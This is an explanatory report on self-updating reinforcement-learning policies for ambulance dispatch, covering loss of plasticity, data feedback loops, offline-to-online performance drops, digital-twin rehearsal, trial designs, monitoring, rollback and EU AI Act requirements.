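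If a network's error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, its plasticity is 0.8. If the error falls only to 0.4, its plasticity is 0.2. A dispatch agent with plasticity that low might adapt very slowly to a hospital closure, even with plenty of new calls to learn from.

Researchers do not know exactly why this happens, according to *AltNet* (2025). Bordne and Biedenkapp found the sharpest losses early in training rather than late. Noise made the losses worse for the four-legged robot and, less clearly, for a walking humanoid. On the easiest task, noise reduced the losses, perhaps because it stopped the agent from settling too soon on a simple behaviour.

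One remedy is to periodically reset the network's weights to random values and let it relearn from stored experience, which Bordne and Biedenkapp did every 200,000 steps. Resets improved results on the two harder tasks, and their overall advantage grew as observations became noisier. Combining resets with layer normalisation worked less well than resets alone at every noise level, so a service cannot assume that adding a second stabiliser will help.

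A reset network has to relearn its task, and *AltNet* reports that full resets cause sharp drops in performance. It also describes an earlier method that keeps several networks and resets one at a time. A dispatch service could instead train a new network on stored calls or in a digital twin while the old policy stays in service, then switch to the new one. This is periodic retraining rather than continual learning, and a version that starts from a fresh network does not inherit the old network's loss of plasticity.

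### When the policy shapes its own data

Like the policy that avoids a bridge, a live learner can stop collecting the data that would correct its mistakes. Suppose an agent places a spare ambulance in the north of a city during an unusually quiet fortnight, measures little benefit and moves it south. From then on, records from the north show only slow responses and provide no new evidence of how much a nearby ambulance would help.

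Patients who give up on slow ambulances and drive to hospital distort the records too. If the north has 20 emergencies a day and a fifth of the patients go by car, the dispatch log shows only 16 calls. An agent that treats the log as a measure of need will underestimate demand by 20% and may reduce cover further, which encourages more people to drive. Behdin and colleagues connect this kind of feedback with research on "performative prediction", which studies forecasts that influence what they predict.

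Learning faster from the same log would only speed up this cycle. Periodic retraining would also miss the missing four unless analysts added hospital records of patients who arrived by car.

Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze, Don't Clone*, found a related cycle in seven groups of simulated tasks. Their agents started with a model of the behaviour in the original training data. The usual method keeps training this model to imitate the agent's recent actions. The model quickly lost the original behaviour, and the agent's actions became less varied, which left less useful experience for the value estimates. Freezing the behaviour model while continuing to update the value estimates broke the cycle and substantially improved results.

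In dispatch, a similar design might use a fixed model of experienced dispatchers to propose several suitable units and let the live learner choose among them. This would keep the options varied, but it would not show what happens in a district that never gets good cover.

### Why bad data outlast the fault

If a data feed fails, a frozen policy makes poor decisions until somebody repairs the feed, but a policy that keeps learning can go on making them after the repair because it has learned from the bad data.

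Suppose a tracking fault adds 5 minutes to the recorded times of 20 trips across a bridge. With a step size of 0.1, the agent's estimate ends up 4.4 minutes too high. After the repair, the agent would need 21 correct records to bring the error below half a minute. But it may now avoid the bridge, so those records could take months to arrive.

A service can reduce the effect of isolated mistakes by limiting how far any one record moves an estimate, but this does little against a persistent mistake. If the service treats every error above 2 minutes as 2 minutes, a single record that is an hour too long raises the estimate by 0.2 minutes instead of 6. But the bridge fault would still add 3.8 minutes over its 20 trips.

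This also makes deliberate manipulation hard to detect. Someone who can alter the data feed could gradually shift the policy by introducing many small, plausible errors. The service could compare the feed with an independent source, such as hospital arrival times, and hold back records that don't match.

Even random errors in the data can do lasting harm. Bordne and Biedenkapp cite earlier work in which noise during training was far more harmful than the same noise after training. In their own tests, mild observation noise was enough to impair soft actor-critic on the two harder tasks. Checking the data before the agent trains on them would help, but the longer a service takes to do this, the less it gains from learning live.

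### The drop when learning goes live

In robotics research, performance often falls when a policy trained on past records or in simulation starts to learn live. The policy's value estimates are most reliable for decisions like those in the training data. The first updates move the policy towards other decisions, some of which look good only because the estimates are wrong.

*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces such failures to diverging value estimates and growing errors on the original data. In a test with a simulated hopping robot, *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) found that performance fell drastically at first but later recovered, and after a million steps was better than at the start.

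Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, measured the drop in six simulated tasks, in which robots crossed mazes, used kitchen appliances, opened a door or turned a pen. The agents could not use the original data once live learning began. The table gives averages over the six tasks:

| Method | Success at the start | Largest drop in the first 100,000 steps | Success after 400,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
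| Cautious value estimates (CQL) | 41% | 39 points | 62% |
| Recalibrated cautious estimates (Cal-QL) | 44% | 35 points | 69% |
| Warm-up with the frozen policy (WSRL) | 45% | 37 points | 84% |
| New value estimates trained at the start of live use (PORL) | 49% | 47 points | 79% |
| Anchoring to the frozen policy (ANCHOR) | 46% | 12 points | 96% |

Most of these methods ended well above their starting level, but some first lost almost all their ability. In live dispatch, a later recovery would not help patients who called while the policy was performing badly.

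The simplest protection is to keep the original data in the training mix. In separate tests, Cho and colleagues often saw performance drop sharply when they removed this data, except where the starting policy was already poor. A dispatch service would usually still have its old records, so it might avoid some of the losses in the table.

ANCHOR instead penalises differences from the frozen policy:

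$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \beta_t\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{frozen}}\right)$$

Q is the estimated value of taking action a in state s, and D_KL measures how much the new policy's decision probabilities differ from the old policy's. The weight β starts high and falls to zero over the first 40,000 to 160,000 steps, depending on the task.

Suppose the frozen policy sends unit 1 in 90% of similar cases and unit 2 in the other 10%, but unit 2 would save 2 minutes according to new estimates. The best anchored policy sends unit 2 in 15% of cases with β at 4 and in 86% with β at 0.5. If the new estimates are wrong, the stronger anchor (β = 4) limits the harm while more evidence comes in.

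Keeping the anchor at full strength could hold back later improvement, while removing it from the start caused large early drops. The protection it gave was also only as good as the original policy. On the door-opening task, every method's success rate fell to zero at some point, including ANCHOR's. Cho and colleagues did not test changing surroundings, which are the main reason to learn live. If the city changed suddenly, an anchor to the old policy could slow the agent's adaptation.

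Training the value estimates before changing the policy seems a natural alternative. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this by training an additional value function on both old data and new data from the frozen policy. Cho and colleagues found that neither a longer warm-up with the frozen policy nor layer normalisation reliably prevented the drop. However, their agents had no old data, which may explain part of the difference.

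How long performance stays down matters as much as how far it falls. In 24 runs with simulated running and hopping robots, *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* reports a median recovery time of 12,000 steps, and every run recovered within 38,000. If one step corresponded to one emergency call, Austin's dispatch policy would take five weeks to recover at the median and nearly four months in the slowest case. The comparison is rough, because a robot's step lasts a fraction of a second and dispatch is a different problem. The paper recommends keeping the original policy as a fallback or delaying aggressive updates.

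Live learning after training in a twin has worked on physical equipment. In *TwinBridge*, Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained laboratory robots in a twin, then let them continue learning on five real tasks, including loading tubes and pipetting. An operator could take over at any time. After at most 25 minutes of live practice per task, the robots succeeded in 98% of their final attempts, compared with 92% for robots that started without the twin-trained policy. Each task had ten final attempts, so the difference was three successes out of 50. Unlike a laboratory, an ambulance service cannot repeat a failed attempt.

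### Rehearsing a change in the twin

A live learner could also practise in a twin whenever conditions change. *TwinLoop* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with vehicles that had to decide whether to run computing tasks on board or send them to one of 16 roadside servers. Each vehicle had its own agent, whose reward was minus the time taken to finish a task.

When conditions changed, the system copied the current state and the agents' policies into the twin. The agents explored there for 500 simulated seconds, which took about 20 seconds because the twin ran 25 times faster. The system then copied the improved policies back to the vehicles, where the agents continued to learn. The table shows the average time to complete a task, in seconds:

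| Change in conditions | Frozen policy | Live learning only | Live learning with one twin session |
|---|---|---|---|
| More vehicles and heavier tasks | 27.0 | 18.3 | 10.2 |
| Half the servers slowed, more frequent tasks | 37.0 | 11.9 | 10.5 |
| Servers restored, lighter tasks | 5.7 | 4.2 | 4.5 |

The twin helped most just after a change, when live learners would otherwise have had to find a new policy by trial and error. It also reduced the longest delays. After the servers slowed, the slowest 1% of tasks took more than 67 seconds with live learning alone and more than 30 seconds with the twin. The twin made little difference once conditions became easy.

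More practice sometimes gave worse results. Two practice sessions after the first change reduced the average to 8.3 seconds, but four raised it to 9.7. After the second change, four sessions gave an average of 12.2 seconds, slightly worse than live learning without the twin.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that kept live exploration to a minimum after each twin session. It averaged 9.7, 11.0 and 4.6 seconds in the three phases, about the same as the version that kept exploring. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from practice in the twin. A service could also use the twin to retrain a policy that then stays fixed.

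This experiment ran entirely in simulation. The "physical" vehicles were simulated with the same traffic software as the twin, and the twin received a perfect copy of their state, so the agents never faced a sim-to-real gap. An ambulance twin would have to start from late and incomplete vehicle data, and a person or an automated system would first have to detect that conditions had changed.

### Starting afresh at every decision

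In *Dynamic Deployment of Mobile Charging Trucks During Natural Disaster Evacuation*, Ma, Bian and Ozbay (2026) prevent drift by discarding each adjustment after use. Their system sends six mobile charging trucks to crowded charging stations during a hurricane evacuation. They trained the policy in a simulation of part of Hillsborough County, Florida, calibrated with traffic speeds from Hurricane Milton in 2024.

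At each decision, a truck's agent goes through four steps:

1. It starts with the original trained policy.
2. It finds the 256 most similar situations in a bank of simulated experience, comparing how near the hurricane is and how many vehicles are waiting per charger.
3. It adjusts the policy towards the choices that worked best in those situations, within a limit on the total difference from the original.
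4. It chooses a station, and the next decision starts again from the original policy.

A bad adjustment can still send a truck to the wrong place, but it cannot build on earlier bad adjustments. The researchers measured the average risk to evacuees from waiting at charging stations, giving more weight to waits close to landfall. Lower scores are better:

| Simulated conditions | No trucks | Trained policy without adjustment | Policy adjusted at each decision |
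|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 30% chance that a charging station fails | 5.7 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 45% chance that a charging station fails | 10.5 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Road failures split the area in two | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

The trained policy alone provided much of the improvement, and the adjustments usually added to it. Results varied considerably between runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. With a 30% chance of station failure, for example, the adjusted policy scored 3.2 ± 1.0 and the unadjusted policy 4.4 ± 0.9.

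This study also took place entirely in simulation. Its title describes an "offline-to-online" framework, but the agents use live data only to find relevant simulated experience. They do not learn from the results of their live decisions, because an evacuation involves too few of them. This avoids most of the instability of live learning, but if the simulator is wrong about how drivers behave in a hurricane, the agents' adjustments will repeat its errors.

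## How can an updated policy be tested before and after it takes over?

No single test can show that a new dispatch policy is safe, so a service would run several, starting with those that put no callers at risk. Suppose a service always sends the nearest suitable ambulance and has now trained a policy to replace that rule. The new policy, called the candidate, sends a different ambulance than the rule would in 10% of dispatches. The service needs to find out whether those choices help or harm callers.

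### Estimating the result from old records

Off-policy evaluation uses records made under one policy to estimate how another would have performed. The best-known method, importance sampling, gives more weight to decisions that the new policy would make more often than the old one did. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) gives the estimator as:

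$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

Here xᵢ is the situation in record i, aᵢ is the unit that was sent, and rᵢ is the result. The old policy chose that unit with probability μ, and the new one would choose it with probability π.

Take the two-ambulance choice, and let the result be the total wait over both calls. Suppose dispatchers sent unit 1 in eight of ten recorded cases and unit 2 in the other two, with total waits of 11 and 13 minutes. The candidate always sends unit 2. The unit 1 records get a weight of 0 ÷ 0.8 = 0, and the unit 2 records get a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5:

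$$\hat{V} = \frac{5 \times 11 + 5 \times 13}{10} = 12 \text{ minutes}$$

That answer is right, but it is based on only two records. If dispatchers had sent unit 2 in only 1% of cases, each of those records would have a weight of 100. In a log of 1,000 cases, a single wait of 60 minutes instead of 12 would raise the estimate by 4.8 minutes.

Long sequences of decisions make this worse because the weights multiply. If dispatchers made each of the candidate's ten consecutive choices 20% of the time, only about one sequence in ten million would match.

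The method fails completely if dispatchers always sent the nearest unit, because the log then contains no case in which unit 2 went. Every record has a weight of zero, so the estimated wait is 0 minutes. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* shows that the error equals the expected result of the missing decisions, which here is 12 minutes. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) defines a measure of how far a new policy's decisions fall outside the log. For the candidate, the decisions the service wants to judge are the 10% that have no counterpart in the log.

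Analysts can drop the unmatched cases, but this usually changes the population the estimate describes, according to *DOLCE* (2025). They can also look for near-ties, much as *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) uses cases close to the boundary between two actions. If one ambulance was 6.0 minutes away and another 6.1, chance largely determined which one went. Comparing such cases could show whether it matters which station loses its ambulance, but it would reveal little about the effect of passing over a unit that is 2 minutes nearer.

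Other fields have more helpful records. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026) could evaluate an algorithm for placing refugees in the United States because past placements were close to random. For ranked lists, *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reduces the error by using data on what people clicked, but dispatch has no comparable data because 911 callers don't choose their ambulance. Dispatchers do sometimes depart from the nearest-unit rule, usually for a reason such as a flooded road. If the log omits the reason, the estimate mixes the effect of the flood with the effect of sending a different ambulance.

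The service can therefore use old records to identify a candidate policy that performs badly when it chooses actions dispatchers have already tried. To test actions they haven't tried, the service needs a simulation or a live test.

### Stress tests in a second twin

The candidate policy may have learned to exploit errors in the twin it was trained in, so analysts should also test it in a second twin. Ideally, a different team builds the second twin and takes travel times from a different source. If the candidate saves 30 seconds per call in the first twin and 2 seconds in the second, at least one twin is wrong about something important. Similar savings in both would be some evidence that the improvement is real, but not proof, because both twins may be based on the same dispatch log and omit the same level crossing.

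Analysts can also use a second twin to test the policy under simulated floods, radio failures and hospital closures. They can add small automatic checks like those Luo and colleagues wrote for their cooling agent. In dispatch, for example, closing a road should never shorten a predicted journey. A computer can run hundreds of these checks on every new version, but they catch only the faults that somebody anticipated.

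### What shadow mode leaves out

In shadow mode, the candidate policy runs on live data and the system logs its advice, but dispatchers don't see it. A few weeks of this can reveal late position reports, slow computation at busy times and advice to send crews who have gone off duty. The log also shows where the candidate disagrees with dispatchers, so experienced staff can review those cases.

Shadow mode is a good test of forecasts. *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting* (Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues, 2019) built risk scores from Swedish records from 2016 and 2017, then compared them with the priorities dispatchers had given patients in 2018. The researchers could see which patients were admitted to hospital or died even though nobody had acted on the scores.

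A dispatch log records results only for choices that were carried out. Suppose the candidate policy advises sending unit 2, but the dispatcher sends unit 1. The log will record how long unit 1 took and how long the next caller waited for unit 2, but not how long unit 2 would have taken to reach the first caller or how much sooner unit 1 would have reached the second.

A further problem is that the candidate's next piece of advice, at 10:20, is for the fleet that the dispatcher's choices produced, with unit 1 busy and unit 2 free. If the service had followed the candidate's earlier advice, unit 1 would be free and unit 2 busy. After a month in shadow mode, the candidate may have given thousands of pieces of advice without ever working with a fleet shaped by its own decisions. A policy that would gradually empty one district of ambulances could therefore pass this test every day.

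### Advice to dispatchers

The next step is to show dispatchers the advice and let them decide. The service can then observe what happens when they follow it, how often they reject it and why. *Ambulance dispatch center pilots proactive relocation policies to enhance effectiveness* (van Buuren, Jagtenberg and colleagues, 2018) reports a 12-week pilot of this kind at a dispatch centre in the Netherlands, using software that recommended where to move free ambulances. The centre then adopted the software permanently. The evaluation covered efficiency and the experiences of dispatchers and managers.

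A service can test a policy's advice by choosing at random when to show it to dispatchers. Comparing calls where dispatchers followed the advice with calls where they refused it would be misleading, because they probably refuse most often in unusual situations. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* describes a Danish trial that used random selection. Whenever a program suspected a cardiac arrest from the call, a random number determined whether the dispatcher received an alert.

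Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, ran a randomised trial in Sweden covering times when patients needing an ambulance outnumbered the ambulances available. Nurses ranked some low-priority patients with the help of a risk score and others in the usual way. The main outcome depended on which patient received the first available ambulance, so the researchers could measure it without waiting to learn who survived. Such trials are still rare, and of the five studies of dispatch support in the review *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, one was a prospective randomised trial.

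### Why randomising single calls can give the wrong answer

Randomising alerts suits tests of cardiac arrest recognition, because recognising one patient's arrest has little effect on the next call. Dispatch decisions, however, affect the next call because callers share the ambulances.

Suppose the service tosses a coin for each call to decide whether the nearest-unit rule or the candidate handles it. Calls come in pairs, as in the original example, and the second caller gets whichever unit remains:

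| | First call (minutes) | Second call (minutes) | Average per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-unit rule used for every call | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Candidate used for every call | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Coin-toss trial, calls given to the nearest-unit rule | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Coin-toss trial, calls given to the candidate | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |

Second callers wait 9 minutes on average in both groups, because in each group half of them follow a first call handled by the nearest-unit rule and half follow one handled by the candidate. The candidate's group therefore has all of the added delay from sending unit 2 but only half of the benefit. The candidate is 2 minutes per call better, but it looks 1 minute worse in the trial.

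Using the candidate policy in one district limits the number of people at risk and keeps most of the benefits and harms within that district. It is also the first test of whether real crews, radios and roads behave as expected when the policy makes the dispatch decisions. But ambulances cross district borders, so the policy could appear to perform well by borrowing units from neighboring districts, where callers outside the trial would wait longer. Success in one district may also not carry over to another, just as DiDi's gains varied from city to city.

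### Switching the whole service back and forth

A switchback trial applies one policy to the whole area for a block of time, then the other, so most of the calls that share ambulances fall under the same policy. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) traces the design to dairy studies in the 1930s and 1940s that alternated each cow's diet.

Some of the effect still carries over from one block to the next. Hu and Wager give an example close to dispatch, in which one policy always sends the nearest driver and another holds back drivers whom later customers are likely to need. After a switch, the nearest-driver policy does unusually well for a while because it starts with well-placed drivers, and the other does unusually badly because it starts with badly placed ones. The trial can therefore greatly understate the benefit of planning ahead.

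A simple calculation gives an idea of the size of this error. Suppose that in permanent use the candidate would shorten the average response by 60 seconds. After each switch, the average moves gradually towards the new policy's level, closing about 63% of the remaining gap every hour. If the two policies strictly alternate, the trial would measure these gains:

| Length of each block | Using all the data | Leaving out the first hour | Leaving out the first two hours |
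|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 24 seconds | 42 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 12 hours | 50 seconds | 56 seconds | 58 seconds |

The discarded hours are called a burn-in period. Hu and Wager prove that burn-in periods also help a trial become accurate sooner. Without them, the error of a standard switchback shrinks no faster than the cube root of the trial's length grows, so halving the error takes a trial at least eight times as long. With suitable burn-in periods, it takes slightly more than four times as long.

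Longer blocks also reduce carryover, but fewer fit into a test. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) warns that a switchback can produce many observations from few independent assignments. Twelve-hour blocks allow only two assignments a day, so one storm could spoil a week's comparison. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) derives the best schedule from how long effects persist and provides a way to estimate that duration from data.

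Analysts must also account for daily patterns and other changes during the trial, as *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) shows. If the candidate ran only at night, for instance, analysts could not separate its effect from that of empty roads. In the cooling experiment, Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each daily handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand.

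Even a perfect switchback trial measures a policy's effect only for the period in which it ran. Hu and Wager point out that the result of a December trial reflects that month's weather and holidays, so applying it to July requires further assumptions.

### How many patients would a trial need?

Suppose the service wants to detect a rise in deaths from 5.0% to 5.5% of patients. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference, and wants an 80% chance of finding a real one. The number of patients needed under each policy is:

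$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.0995}{0.005^2} \approx 31{,}200$$

p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from 80% power. The trial needs about 62,400 patients in total.

Patients in the same block share the same traffic, weather and workload, so each adds less information than an independent patient would. The usual correction multiplies the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients in a block and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. At Austin's volume of 338 calls a day, a three-hour block has about 42 calls. With a correlation of 0.01, the correction is 1.41:

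| Difference to detect | Days without correlation | Days with correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute in average response time | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5 seconds in average response time | 214 | 302 |
| Deaths rising from 5.0% to 5.5% | 185 | 261 |

The response-time figures assume a standard deviation of 4 minutes. The correlation of 0.01 is also assumed and would probably be higher for response times, since one traffic jam delays many crews. Leaving out the first hour of every block would lengthen the mortality trial to nearly a year. If only a fifth of calls were serious enough to include, the trial would take several years.

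A service can detect a large change in response time within days, but a gain as small as the 5 seconds in the Nashville simulation would take most of a year to confirm. If the candidate policy raised the death rate by half a percentage point, about 156 extra patients would die under it before the trial reached its full size. Planned interim checks would let the service stop earlier, but they would mainly catch larger differences.

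### When the policy changes during the trial

Even without correlation, the mortality trial in Austin would last 185 days. A policy that changed every day would go through 185 versions in that time, each handling about 170 calls, and the result would be an average over all of them. If the first 180 versions were slightly better than the old rule and the last five were much worse, the average could favour the learner even though the version in use when the trial ended was much worse than the old rule.

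Such a trial can test the learning procedure and its safeguards. The cooling experiment in effect did this, because its agent retrained daily. Luo and colleagues could not test variants of the agent, since each would have had to run alongside the original for too long.

Live learning also violates the assumption, in Hu and Wager's analysis of switchbacks, that the effects of past decisions fade. Ambulances return to their posts within hours, but what the agent learned in Monday's block is still in its value estimates on Friday, and a burn-in period can't remove it. If the agent learns only during its own blocks, it also gets half the experience it would get in full use, so the trial may understate how well it adapts.

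If a policy stays fixed for a month, the service can test its response times for a week or two and, if it passes, put that same version into full use. A month is too short for a mortality trial, so the service would have to approve each version on response times and other measures that give results quickly, then track deaths across many versions together.

### New York's hospital recommendations

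New York's fire department uses a tool that suggests the closest suitable hospital for each part of the city. Where hospitals are close together, it is hard to tell which one is quickest to reach. *Data analytics for improved closest hospital suggestion for EMS operations* (Olivier, Adams and colleagues, 2022) estimated travel times by combining data from city-owned vehicles with records of past ambulance trips. Many routes had few recorded trips, so the method allowed for uncertainty in the estimates.

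The department introduced the new recommendations in December 2020. Bathurst reports a saving of about a minute on the transports affected, while Columbia University's *Columbia and FDNY Work to Improve Emergency Response Across NYC* (2026) reports 1 minute 24 seconds on roughly one in ten ambulance responses, or about 8 seconds averaged over all responses.

Olivier and colleagues used a statistical analysis of travel times to attribute the shorter journeys to the new recommendations, but none of these accounts mentions a randomised comparison. This makes the size of the gain less certain, because the pandemic was changing the city's traffic and calls at the same time. The measure also covers only the journey to hospital, not the wait for an ambulance or the patient's recovery.

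In January 2021 the department added the tool that Lelo de Larrea and colleagues had tested in simulation. It sends some patients to hospitals with more room. Staff run it each evening with that day's figures on available beds, and the recommendations stay in force for 24 hours (Evarts, 2021, *Optimizing FDNY Ambulance Response*). At launch it covered only general emergency patients, who make up about 80% of transports.

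Neither tool is a self-updating dispatch policy. The evening calculation uses new data, but its method stays the same, and it doesn't learn from the results of its recommendations. Columbia University says the project's next phase includes new dispatch tools.

The effect of a recommendation also depends on the rules for following it. In March 2025, FDNY told crews not to override the recommended hospital, with exceptions that mostly require a doctor's approval (*Transportation of Patients to Nearest Appropriate Ambulance Destination*). FOX 5 NY's *FDNY orders ambulances to take patients to closest hospital, sparking backlash* describes a family who refused the ambulance and drove the patient to a hospital they preferred because it had more Chinese-speaking staff. Such patients drop out of the transport records, so average ambulance times could fall without those patients reaching a hospital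 any sooner.

### Monitoring and alarm thresholds

Once the candidate policy is in full use, the service has to notice when it stops working well. Missing vehicle positions show up within minutes and poor demand forecasts within days, but a change in survival may take months to detect. A rise in overrides is also an early sign, because dispatchers often notice a problem before it affects the averages.

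Uber's matching system relies less on its predictions when they become less accurate, and an ambulance service could do the same. It would compare predicted future delays with actual ones, grouped by broad area and time as Uber groups its trips, and give the predictions less weight if the errors grew. As their weight fell, the policy would gradually move towards the familiar rule of sending the nearest unit.

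Other faults call for a clear alarm. Suppose a service has 100 urgent calls a day, of which 10% are normally late, and a fault raises the true rate to 15%. The table assumes that each call is late or on time independently of the others:

| Alarm when this many calls are late in a day | False alarms when nothing is wrong | Average time to detect the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | One every 25 days | 2.3 days |
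| 20 | One every 500 days | 9.4 days |

With the lower threshold, the service finds the fault a week sooner, but staff who investigate a false alarm every month may start to ignore the alarms. A service could use the lower threshold to start a review and the higher one to withdraw the policy. It also needs separate alarms for each district and for the longest waits, because a citywide average can hide problems in either.

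### Rollback and the fallback rule

To investigate an alarm, engineers need to know which version of the policy was in use for each decision, what data it received, what it advised and what the dispatcher did. They also need the data and settings used to train that version. With periodic retraining, the service can archive each release. A live learner may change after every call, so the service would have to save copies often enough to reconstruct a decision.

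Rollback means returning to an earlier version that worked. Engineers can do this in seconds if they have kept the files, but the ambulances stay where the faulty version left them, and it may take hours to restore normal cover. The earlier version may also be out of date if, for example, a hospital has closed since its release. If bad data caused the fault, engineers must also remove that data from the training records, or the next version will learn the same mistake.

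When no earlier version is safe to use, the service needs a separately tested fallback rule, such as sending the nearest suitable unit. This rule relies on vehicle positions, so both it and the learned policy would fail if the tracking system broke down, as London's vehicle data did in 1992. Dispatchers would then have to confirm positions by radio and choose units themselves, which they can do quickly only if they have practised. A switchback trial gives the service regular practice in returning to the old rule, but the service has to schedule drills once the trial ends.

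## What do law and official guidance require of a dispatch system that keeps learning?

The European Union will allow a dispatch policy to keep learning in service, but its developer must either plan and assess the changes in advance or reassess the system after any substantial change. These rules apply from 2 December 2027. In the United States, federal rules on AI bind federal agencies, but cities and counties run most 911 centres. Official advice to those centres includes no safeguards for systems that learn after deployment.

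### Which dispatch tools are high-risk?

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies most of its requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the uses that qualify, and point 5(d) includes AI that classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid, or decides who gets help first. This covers a learned dispatch policy, whether it was trained in a digital twin or on live calls.

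The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system only by its intended use, so a service cannot avoid the high-risk classification by having dispatchers approve each decision. One example is a wildfire system that recommends where to station crews, which is high-risk even though staff make the decision. Software that recommends waiting posts for ambulances would probably be high-risk too.

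A general disaster forecast is not on the list of high-risk uses, but the Commission assesses linked components as one system if together they influence a dispatch. The Nashville design, which has a separate forecast and planner, would therefore count as high-risk.

The draft excludes simulators that train human responders from the high-risk category because they neither classify real calls nor dispatch anyone. It does not discuss simulators that train an agent. By the same reasoning, a digital twin used only for training would probably not be high-risk, but the policy trained in it would be once a service intended to use that policy for dispatch.

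The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems were originally due to apply in August 2026. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them. Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems. The Council of the EU has since given final approval, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin.

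A system already in service on that date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly. However, the 2024 text of the Act requires public authorities to make such systems comply by 2 August 2030, so a city ambulance service could not rely on this exemption indefinitely.

### When does an update need a new assessment?

Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider (usually the developer) must check it against the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. Under the European Commission's online copy of *Article 43*, providers of dispatch systems carry out this assessment themselves, without an outside body, although the Commission can change this later. According to a notice on the copy, it does not yet include the changes the 2026 amendment made to the article.

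A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes this as either a change that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture, or a change in the system's purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment.

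A policy retrained every quarter fits these rules fairly easily. At Austin's call volume, each version would handle about 31,000 calls, and the provider would have three months to prepare the next. If the provider keeps the same network, reward and tests and adds only newer calls to the training data, it has a good argument that the update is not a substantial modification. Extending the policy from ambulances to fire engines would be much harder to defend as a routine update.

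A policy that learns after every call would go through about 123,000 versions a year. Nobody could assess them one by one, so the provider would have to define a permitted range of changes beforehand. The provider could limit how far each estimate can move from the assessed version, and test the policy at both ends of that range. A statement that "the policy will improve with experience" is less precise and hardly counts as a predetermined change.

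Such a limit also restricts what the policy can learn. In the two-ambulance example, the assessed estimates were 16 minutes for sending unit 1 and 12 for sending unit 2. After demand shifted, the true figures were 13 and 15. Suppose the agent explores enough to learn this, but each estimate can move only so far:

| Largest permitted change | Estimate for unit 1 | Estimate for unit 2 | Agent's choice |
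|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 15 | 13 | Unit 2, which is now worse |
| 2 minutes | 14 | 14 | A tie |
| 3 minutes | 13 | 15 | Unit 1, which is now better |

A narrow range makes the learner easier for the provider to assess, but may leave it unable to respond to the kind of change that justified live learning. Widening the range lets the learner adapt but gives the provider many more possible policies to test. The Act does not specify how precisely a provider must describe the changes.

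An emergency service that buys a policy and retrains it on local calls also needs to check the vendor's plan. If the retraining amounts to a substantial modification, the service can become the provider under the Act and take on the provider's duties.

### Must the developer prevent feedback loops?

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in service to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. Developers must also take measures against any such feedback loops that remain.

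This applies to a dispatch system that learns during live operation and cuts ambulance cover in a district because patients there have given up on calling ambulances and so no longer appear in the call log. The developer could add hospital records to the log and set a minimum level of cover for every district.

It is less clear whether Article 15(4) covers a policy that engineers retrain every quarter. The European Commission's recital describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", and a frozen policy does not adapt between releases. But its decisions can still affect the call records used to retrain it each quarter, creating the same feedback loop. Article 10 of the Act probably covers this case, because it requires providers to examine training data for bias, especially where a system's outputs affect its later inputs.

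A developer who retrains the system every quarter has more time to comply than one whose system learns continuously. If hospital records arrive six weeks after the calls, analysts can still add most of them before the next training run. A continuously learning system would already have adjusted to the incomplete log, so its developer would need a faster source of data or have to delay learning until the hospital records arrived.

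### What must a dispatcher be able to do?

Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally and guard against relying on it too much. They must also be able to reject its advice and stop it safely. The oversight must suit the risks and the system's degree of autonomy, but the Act does not require a person to approve every dispatch.

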